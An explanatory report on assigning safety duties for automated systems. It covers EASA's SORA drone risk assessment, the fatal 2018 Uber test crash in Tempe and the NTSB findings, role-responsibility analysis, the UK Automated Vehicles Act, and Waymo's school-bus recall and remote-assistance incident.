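EASA assigns a drone of this size an impact area of 6.5 square metres and assumes that most impacts are fatal. With 1,500 people per square kilometre, all outdoors, a crash would kill about 0.01 people on average. If nine in ten were indoors, the average would be about 0.001.

| | Losses of control per hour | Deaths per crash | Deaths per million hours |
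|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL IV, nobody sheltered | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1 |
| SAIL III, 90% sheltered | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | About 1 |

The roofs therefore allow the company to meet the same target with a drone that goes out of control ten times as often, so they do not make the approved flight safer overall.

### Integrity and assurance

The SAIL sets how robust each safeguard must be. Robustness combines integrity, which is how much the safeguard reduces risk, with assurance, which is how confident one can be in that reduction. A safeguard's robustness rating is the lower of the two. A parachute that would prevent 99% of deaths has low robustness if its maker has only asserted this, and extra testing cannot raise the rating of a parachute that barely slows the drone.

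For low assurance, the applicant's declaration is generally enough, although the authority may ask for evidence later. For medium assurance, the applicant must normally give the authority the evidence, unless they have followed a method published by EASA. For high assurance, the authority or a body it designates checks the claim.

### Who must supply what

SORA has 17 safety objectives. The operator must show that the flight meets every objective required at its SAIL, but other organisations produce much of the evidence. At SAIL III, the main duties divide as follows.

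| Organisation | Main duties | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Competence, maintenance, flight procedures, crew fitness, checks that the drone matches its approved configuration | Audit before the first flight, maintenance log, tests of emergency procedures, records of working hours |
| Designer and manufacturer | Reliability, radio link, pilot's controls, weather limits, protection against pilot error, consistent production | Hazard assessment, test results, statements of compliance with EASA's methods |
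| Training organisation | Teaching the crew to fly, handle emergencies and work together | Syllabus and training records |
| Outside service provider | Satellite navigation, mobile data or other services the flight depends on | Service agreement giving quality, availability and responsibilities |

The operator remains responsible for choosing an adequate outside service and, at SAIL III, for monitoring it during flight. If the drone needs a mobile network to stay under control, the crew also needs a procedure for losing the connection, because a contract promising good coverage does not help them when the signal fails over a valley.

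As in a robot cell, this division works only if the parties share information. A designer may choose whether to share its design evidence with an operator, so an operator could be unable to apply for approval because it lacks the designer's test results. From SAIL III upward, an operator must also have a procedure for telling the designer about design-related problems that arise in service. The designer may learn of a weak motor mount, for example, only from the people flying the drone.

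Flying hours can count as evidence for some objectives. If a drone completes *n* representative hours without a loss of control, its true rate of losing control is below 3/*n* per hour with 95% confidence. EASA therefore asks for at least 30 hours at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III. SAIL IV would require 30,000 hours, which EASA considers impractical. An operator approved at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre could use 3,000 hours without a loss of control to justify flying at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000. The hours count only if the procedures are the same and no change to the drone invalidates the argument.

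### How a parachute moves the duties

The company now adds a parachute that reduces the chance of a death by about 90%, with medium assurance. This takes another point off the ground class, from 4 to 3, and lowers the flight from SAIL III to SAIL II.

| Duty | SAIL IV, no ground mitigation | SAIL III, roofs | SAIL II, roofs and parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the drone | EASA verifies the design | Designer assesses hazards and states compliance | Usually no proof required |
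| Operator's competence | Operator holds a certificate and the authority verifies its competence | Authority audits the operator before the first flight | Operator documents its procedures |
| Outside services | Authority validates their performance | Operator holds evidence | Operator declares them adequate |
| Parachute | None | None | Its designer supplies evidence; operator maintains it and trains the crew |

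Credit for the shelter that roofs provide relaxes ten of the 17 objectives, seven of which belong to the designer alone, so one declaration by the operator removes EASA's check of the drone. There is some logic to this, because an inspector can see whether a suburb has roofs more easily than whether a flight computer is reliable. But the declaration relies on the average share of residents who are indoors. If half of them are in their gardens on a hot Saturday, five times as many people are exposed as the credit assumes.

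The parachute's designer and the operator's technicians take on work that would otherwise fall to the drone's designer. EASA says that no single failure should both cause a loss of control and make the parachute less effective, so a parachute that deploys only on a signal from the main flight computer would be a poor choice.

The company also has to widen its buffer, because wind carries a drone sideways as it descends by parachute. Under the simple rule, a drone flying at a height of 60 metres needs a buffer 60 metres wide. With a parachute that descends at 5 metres per second, the drone takes 12 seconds to land, and an 8 m/s wind carries it 96 metres. If the wider buffer includes a block of flats with more than 5,000 people per square kilometre, the ground class rises by one, which cancels the parachute's credit.

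The parachute would earn two points of credit only if it cut the risk by 99% and deployed automatically. EASA would then have to verify it, even if the rest of the flight needed only declarations.

### Keeping the drone inside its area

A drone that stops responding to commands may fly past the buffer. SORA therefore includes separate containment requirements, which limit how often this happens depending on who is nearby. The company assesses the surrounding area out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres. Its drone would cover 3.6 kilometres, so it uses 5. It takes the average population density of this area because a runaway drone could go in any direction. It also checks for large outdoor crowds within a kilometre of the planned airspace.

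A lower SAIL can require stricter containment. If 60,000 people are watching a football match within that kilometre, the flight needs low containment at SAIL III but medium containment at SAIL II. Using the parachute to reduce the SAIL from III to II therefore raises the containment requirement while relaxing others.

For low or medium containment, the drone may leave its permitted airspace less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or its designer must show that no single failure likely to occur in its lifetime could make it leave. High containment lowers the limit to once in 10,000 hours and requires EASA to verify the design. Version 2.5 is more lenient on containment than version 2.0. In 2023 slides on the draft, EASA described the two versions as fully compatible except for this lower requirement.

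### Flights in which no pilot can intervene

EASA accepts that a flight may be so automated that the remote pilot cannot intervene. SORA has no separate assurance level (SAIL) for such flights. The SAIL depends on the drone's size and speed, the people and aircraft around it, and the mitigations, regardless of how the drone makes its decisions.

From SAIL III upwards, the designer must normally ensure that the flight control system prevents a pilot's mistake from taking the drone beyond its safe speed or structural limits. This requirement does not apply if the operator shows that the pilot is not involved in control.

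That makes sense for an objective about human error, but an automated controller can also give a bad command. The designer has to address such commands mainly under the reliability objective, which is worded in terms of malfunctions and failures. A neural network that misclassifies a glass roof as open sky has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, because every component is working as built. At SAIL II, designers do not normally have to show that they meet the reliability objective. EASA makes an exception for novel or complex features with little operating history, but even then a statement with a simple written justification and diagrams is enough. This is much less than the verified monitor and fallback that ASTM F3269 requires, and an operator using a learned controller would be wise to ask for both.

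EASA's definition of control also fits these flights badly. It counts an operation as under control while the remote crew can manage the situation without immediate danger to others. If the crew cannot intervene, the designer's automatic functions must manage the situation instead. The operator is still responsible for the safety of the flight, and so needs to know what those functions will do when the radio link, navigation or a motor fails.

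### Limits of the risk model

SORA covers deaths but not non-fatal injuries. It also excludes damage to critical infrastructure, so a company inspecting power lines would need a separate assessment of the chance of cutting power to a hospital. It leaves collisions between drones to a future version, although EASA expects operators with many drones to keep their own drones apart.

The ground classes are broad. A district with 4,500 people per square kilometre is in the same class as the suburb with 1,500, although the rough calculation above gives about three deaths per million hours for the district and one for the suburb. EASA describes SORA's assumptions as conservative, and some clearly are. For example, an operator must use the population density of the densest part of the route, even if the drone spends only seconds over it. Operators can also calculate the ground risk more precisely,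 but they have more reason to do so when they expect the result to lower their class than to raise it.

Population maps based on census data can understate the risk to people on the ground, because they may show shopping and industrial areas as empty when nobody lives there. EASA lets authorities require corrected maps, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA launches SORA 2.5 compatible release of IAM Hub* reports that EASA's online platform now includes population and land-use data prepared with the member states. Air risk classes are rougher still because they describe typical traffic, and a large fire could bring many helicopters into quiet airspace within minutes. EASA has operators and authorities set up a way to warn of local changes, which again depends on somebody running it.

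### Differences between authorities

SORA deliberately uses flexible terms such as "suitable" and "reasonably practicable" so that a one-person business does not need as much paperwork as an airline, but inspectors can disagree about what these terms require. EASA also lets national authorities ask for different evidence to reflect local conditions, and at SAIL III and below each authority may decide whether to accept a designer's statement. Authorities in one country could therefore raise new questions about a drone already approved in another.

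Unmanned Airspace reported that one of EASA's stated aims in adopting version 2.5 was more uniform application, and that Europe's drone industry welcomed the change. EASA has since built eSORA, a tool that automates the assessment and helps with flights in several countries, though at first only member states and a task force could use it. Shared tools and maps should lead two authorities to the same ground class, but they help less in deciding whether an emergency procedure is good enough.

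### The American proposal

The United States has no comparable general scheme in force for flights beyond the pilot's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial operators need an individual waiver for such flights under the current rules, Part 107. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new rules, Part 108, to replace what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. The FAA sent the final rule for White House review in July 2026 without making its content public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

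Like SORA, the proposal places duties on organisations. AirData, which sells drone software, contrasts it with Part 107, which is for individual remote pilots. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes the proposal as intended for autonomous flights with minimal human supervision. Drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

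The two schemes differ most clearly on who is responsible for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Under SORA, the drone operator must reduce the risk of collision, using observers or detection equipment if necessary. Under the US proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to the drone. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft using airports and heliports, for Class B and C controlled airspace, and for the most densely populated areas.

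Pilots could avoid this duty by carrying a suitable transmitter. Those without one might be unable to fulfil it, because a small drone is hard to see from a cockpit. At 50 metres per second, a pilot who spots a drone 300 metres ahead has six seconds to react. The same problem arises when a robot is assigned more of the braking than its brakes can supply. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

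## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first person to die in a crash involving an autonomous test vehicle. Uber did not have to show who would keep each safeguard working before it tested the cars, as European drone operators have to do before they may fly. Arizona required no application, and companies that kept a person in the car did not have to send a statement that they were following the rules.

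The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person on board, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents to find their causes but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

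### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing a wide, lit road about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was approaching at about 45 mph, the speed limit, and its radar first detected her when it was a little over 100 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
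| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
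| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout, but the software could not determine that she was crossing. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, treated her as a new object, and based its prediction on what that type of object usually did. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. By default, it did not predict that anyone would cross the road away from a crosswalk, and it could predict this only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

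Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its operators routinely met jaywalkers, and its operator training used motorised dummies to simulate such encounters. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to prevent the crash, but it does not show how well the new version would handle other pedestrians, because Uber was testing it on a crash it already knew about.

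### A delay before braking

Uber had programmed the car to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require unusually hard or sudden braking. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber wanted to avoid nuisance activations, as the designers of Auto GCAS did. But Auto GCAS waits only while there is still room to recover, whereas Uber's delay began when there was almost no room left. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

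Uber designed the car to brake hard if the danger remained after the delay, but only when this could prevent the collision completely. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the car instead sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

The limits on braking mattered as much as the delay. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation suggests that if it had started braking at that moment, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph.

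| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, with Uber's original limits | About 35 mph |
| No delay, with braking allowed to build four times as fast | About 23 mph |

Removing the delay alone would therefore have achieved little. Uber later removed it, let the braking increase four times as fast, and allowed the car to brake hard to soften a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

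### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In most cases, braking gave her enough time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed in the crash. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy. The standard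 Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

Before Uber resumed testing nine months later, its engineers changed the frequency of their own radars and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the braking commands. The safeguard had therefore been practicable, and Uber would have had to justify testing without it under the principle that a company must reduce risk as far as practicable.

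Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. That operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB pointed out that a second operator might have both spotted a hazard and reminded the first to pay attention.

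### The operator's attention and the company's checks

Vasquez spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel half a kilometre at the speed limit. It came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Phone records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

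The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer in the car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from more than 190 metres away.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. This should have warned managers that the problem extended beyond one person, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times and received a performance award in late 2017 for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

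People monitoring a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, which psychologists call automation complacency. Making the automation more reliable can therefore make people less attentive to it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

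The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The test division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of road testing. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

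### A bow-tie of the crash

Bow-tie analysis diagrams how several safeguards relate to one event. Engineers put the event they want to avoid in the middle, then draw lines to it from each threat on the left that could cause it, and from it to each possible consequence on the right. They place barriers along the lines, on the left to prevent the event and on the right to limit the harm if it happens. They can also mark escalation factors, which make a barrier less effective, and name the person or organisation responsible for each barrier.

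Ryan Conmy and colleagues drew a bow-tie diagram of the Tempe crash from the NTSB's findings. The threat on the far left is a pedestrian crossing a major road. The event in the middle is a pedestrian in the car's path, and the consequence on the far right is death or severe injury. The main barriers are between these elements.

| Side | Barrier | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Detecting and classifying the pedestrian | The classification kept changing |
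| Left | Predicting the pedestrian's path | The software discarded earlier positions |
| Left | Warning the operator | Uber suppressed warnings to avoid false alarms |
| Left | Braking or steering by Uber's system | The delay and the braking limits |
| Both | Action by the operator | Distraction, little monitoring, no second operator |
| Right | Volvo's emergency braking | Uber had switched it off |
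| Right | Treatment by the emergency services | They responded promptly but could not save Herzberg |

The operator appears on both sides because she could have acted as soon as Herzberg was visible or after Herzberg entered the car's path.

The path prediction, the warning and the automatic braking all relied on the classification, so one classification error weakened the first four of the car's seven barriers together. A bow-tie does not show this kind of common-cause failure unless someone adds it, so the seven barriers make the car look better protected than it was. Only the operator and Volvo's braking could have stopped the car without Uber's software, and Uber had made the operator less reliable and disabled Volvo's braking.

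### From barriers to roles

Most of the barriers belonged to Uber. The only other roles named in the diagram are the operator and the emergency services. It leaves out the regulators, the lawmakers and the directors who were pressing for results, because none of them was responsible for a barrier. An analyst would not normally draw a barrier that does not exist, such as a government review of the company's test plans.

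Ryan Conmy and colleagues went through the NTSB's findings and recorded, for each one, the role involved, its duties under good practice and under the law, whether the finding contributed to the crash, and whether anyone faced legal liability. Eleven of the 17 entries in their table definitely contributed to the crash.

| Role | Contributing findings | Liability, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Six: little monitoring of operators, limited risk analysis, delayed braking, disabled Volvo braking, removal of the second operator, poor safety culture | Untested, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family |
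| Regulators and lawmakers | Three: gaps in regulatory, state and federal oversight | None |
| Operator | One: inattention | Criminal case in progress |
| Pedestrian | One: crossing where she did | None |

These counts do not measure how much each party contributed, because one long look at a phone may matter more than several management failings, and splitting a finding in two would change the total. The table is more useful for showing how the duties depended on each other. Uber had to train the operator before she could do her job properly, and then check that she was doing it. No regulator required a safety assessment, so nobody outside the company challenged its decision to rely on her. Ryan Conmy and colleagues found no specific legal duty behind any of Uber's six failings.

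They propose adding an argument about roles to the safety case. Its main claim is that the team has identified every role associated with the causes of a risk, as far as possible, and has reduced each role's contribution to an acceptable level. The team supports this in three steps:

1. It identifies the roles, including those in design, management and regulation.
2. It works out how each role could contribute to each risk, and which roles rely on others.
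3. It shows that each contribution is under control, or explains why further measures are impracticable.

They also suggest claiming that no role passes an unacceptable risk to another. Uber would have found this claim hard to support in autumn 2017, when it removed the second operator, because it would have had to show who would now notice if the remaining operator stopped watching. Answering that a supervisor reviewed the video would have been acceptable only with records of regular reviews.

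The structure is still an outline. Ryan Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have no method yet for finding all the roles, and that the problem of many hands may hide some of them.

### Modelling role responsibility

Largely the same team developed a method for part of this problem in *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024). The method builds a diagram from statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Each link between an actor and an occurrence specifies the kind of responsibility, such as a task, a legal duty or a causal contribution. Other links show which actors are subordinate to others and which use something another actor produces.

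For example, Uber's driving system has the task of warning about collisions, and the operator uses the warning when deciding whether to intervene. Analysts then test each occurrence with a set of prompts:

- Is it missing or insufficient?
- Is it early, late or in the wrong order?
- Is it incorrect?
- Have two actors been given the same or conflicting tasks?
- Does the wrong actor have the task, or does one actor have too many?

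A late warning will probably make the operator's response late too. Analysts can trace the delay back to the engineers who designed the warning and ask what those engineers should change. Using the same prompts, analysts would also have asked about an operator who had to watch the road, hover over the controls and record events on a tablet.

Ryan and colleagues model the Tempe driving system as a cause of the late intervention but not as something that can be blamed. They hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture. They are less willing to blame the company for the poor risk analysis, because staff were under pressure to deliver and may not have acted freely. This is debatable, since pressure on an engineer may excuse the engineer without excusing the company that applied it. Ryan and colleagues represent Uber as a single actor because public documents do not name the individuals,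 so their model cannot separate the company's responsibility from that of its engineers.

They also accept that knowing about the accident helped them build the model. Their second example, a system that predicts complications of diabetes, is a better test because they analysed it before any accident.

### How the legal cases ended

In 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. Uber settled the family's civil claim without admitting liability, so no court ruled on the disabled braking or the missing second operator.

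Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

The prosecution said the safety driver had been watching *The Voice* on her phone. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her bag and that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's records showed no activity. Because of her plea, no jury had to decide between these accounts. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending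 her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

### Was the operator a liability sink?

A liability sink is a human operator who takes the blame for what an automated system does without real control over it. Ryan and colleagues use the term for operators who did not create the system's outputs and may not understand them well enough to correct them. A company can benefit from having such an operator, because a court may see the person at the wheel as the obvious one to punish.

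Parts of the description fit Vasquez. She did not choose the braking delay, disable Volvo's system or remove her colleague, yet she was the only person convicted. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Uber had also given her a task that people are known to do badly, and the NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of it.

But she had more control than the term implies. She could disengage the system by braking, steering or pressing a knob. Uber had trained her for three weeks and told her not to use a phone and to keep her hands and foot near the controls. Arizona law also banned drivers from watching video. If she had been looking at the road, she would probably have had time to prevent the crash or reduce its severity without any warning from the software. Complacency may explain why an operator's attention drifts, but it is a weaker excuse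 for starting a television programme before the drive and leaving it on.

A slightly different crash would be a clear case of a liability sink. Suppose Vasquez had watched the road for the whole shift, glanced at the tablet for three seconds to record an unusual event, as Uber asked, and looked up one second before the impact. Doing her job would have left her too little time to prevent the death, so convicting her would have punished her for Uber's design.

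Vasquez was therefore at fault, but so was Uber, which relied on her. The legal outcome was lopsided mainly because no court ever examined Uber's decisions. Punishing her alone also gave other companies little reason to check whether their operators were awake, although the NTSB's criticism and Uber's loss of permission to test in Arizona may have given them one.

### Moving duties to the company in Britain

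Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the company behind a self-driving system legal duties that Uber did not have in Arizona. It follows the approach the Law Commissions recommended and separates the roles involved in automated driving.

| Role | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer | How the vehicle drives, and keeping it up to the required standard |
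| User-in-charge, a person in a position to take control | Taking over when the vehicle requests it; not responsible for how the vehicle drives itself before then |
| Licensed operator of journeys with no user-in-charge | Overseeing the vehicles and dealing with problems during a journey |
| Government | Authorising vehicles, monitoring them in use and imposing sanctions |

The law requires the vehicle to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) sets out draft principles for judging whether it does, including hazard perception and staying within the authorised domain. The government may also use these principles when deciding whether to investigate or punish a company after an incident.

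If an authorised car had caused the Tempe crash under this system, the investigation would have started with the company. A user-in-charge does not have to watch the road while the car drives itself, and becomes responsible again only after being asked to take over and given time to do so. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact would not have made the user-in-charge responsible. Herzberg's death would also have given the regulator a reason to question the company's authorisation.

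However, most of this system was not yet in operation in late 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including the authorisation of self-driving vehicles. The consultation on the safety principles closed in September 2026, and the government planned to put the final version before Parliament in 2027. The government had also asked for views on the duties of users-in-charge and the licensing of operators (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026, *Regulating the future*), but it had not published a response by late July.

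The UK's permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services came into force early. Companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not advertise a car to the public as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless the government has recognised it as able to drive itself. This should make it clearer to drivers when they still have to watch the road.

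Uber and the British company Wayve began London's first paid service on 3 September 2026, carrying passengers in cars with licensed drivers. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars operate under ordinary private-hire licences rather than the new permits. The driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving. At that time, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

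These drivers do much the same job as Vasquez did. The Act will protect people who let an authorised car drive itself, but it does not remove responsibility from drivers employed to supervise cars without that authorisation. For protection, they still depend on the company to check their attention, give them breaks and keep the car's other safeguards switched on.

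## Waymo's failure to stop for school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In autumn 2025, some began driving past stopped school buses. No driver could correct the mistake, so Waymo had to find the fault and fix it in about 3,000 cars.

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off, because a child may cross the road in front of the bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while the signals are on.

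### From a software release to a recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its filing with the road safety regulator, traces the fault to a software update dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drove it on while the stop arm was still out.

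Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. A media report described a Waymo car in Atlanta on the same day coming out of a side street, stopping at a school bus, then driving round its front and down its far side, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

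In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reported 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to say that updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

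Some of those five cars may not yet have had the new software, but that cannot explain the later cases. The district told Reuters of another incident on 1 December, according to Republic World (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had confirmed 24 incidents by mid-January. That is five more in about eight weeks that included two school holidays, or roughly one per week of school, compared with 1.5 a week earlier.

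Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported no collisions and 12 citations, the last on 14 November. It counted only citations it had linked to this fault, which may be why its total is lower than the district's.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA had announced no result by early December.

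The fix may still have helped. Waymo's cars drove with the fault for about two months before the fix, and the period since is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 30 in the year after, for example, most would have come after it even though the weekly rate fell by three-quarters. The real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the regulator's filing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

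### Confirming a fix across a fleet

Waymo had updated all the recalled cars 23 days before it filed the recall. It owns the cars, so it had no other owners to notify, and the update required no workshop visits. When a carmaker recalls a faulty brake hose, it has to write to owners and have dealers fit a new one, and some owners never bring their cars in.

That speed is a large advantage, but a software fix is harder to check than a new hose, because a mechanic can't tell by inspecting a car that it will stop for the next school bus. A faulty fix also affects every car at once. An update may also contain other changes, as Waymo's November release did, and any of them can create a new fault, as the August release did.

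*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports Waymo's view that recall procedures do not suit software that changes continuously. This is a fair criticism of sending letters to owners, but a recall also puts on public record the date a company says it completed a fix. NHTSA could separate the incidents before the fix from those after it only because Waymo had named 17 November as the day it finished.

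Waymo says it validated the correction before sending it out, but the filing does not describe the tests. In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. Such a test can show whether the software recognises a stop arm, but it will probably miss a failure that depends on traffic.

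Evidence from the road takes longer to collect. As with a drone's flying hours, *t* weeks without a violation show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*t* a week. Two weeks without a violation in Austin would therefore barely have shown that the rate had fallen from 1.5 a week. To show with the same confidence that it had fallen by at least nine-tenths, Waymo would need 20 school weeks without a violation. Its claim of no citations since March covers roughly that long, excluding the summer holiday. If the claim is correct, it is good evidence of a large improvement in Austin. It is weaker evidence for places where buses have no cameras, and it becomes weaker with every new release because the earlier weeks tested different software.

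Waymo may also have fixed only one of several faults. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that the recall's explanation does not match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. A fix that keeps stopped cars waiting would not help cars that fail to stop.

### A wrong answer from remote staff

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and correctly stopped, before any other vehicle did. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles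 with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, and there were no crashes.

Waymo's remote agents advise the software but do not steer the cars. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, at four centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The fleet has about 3,000 cars, more than 40 per agent, so agents respond to requests and cannot watch each car.

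*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, found that half of Waymo's agents work overseas and need only a local driving licence. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help. The report also says the Michigan agent may have seen outdated information because of a slow connection. This seems unlikely to be the main cause, because Waymo reports an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds within the United States, and both the car and the bus were standing still. The NTSB has not yet said why the agent answered no.

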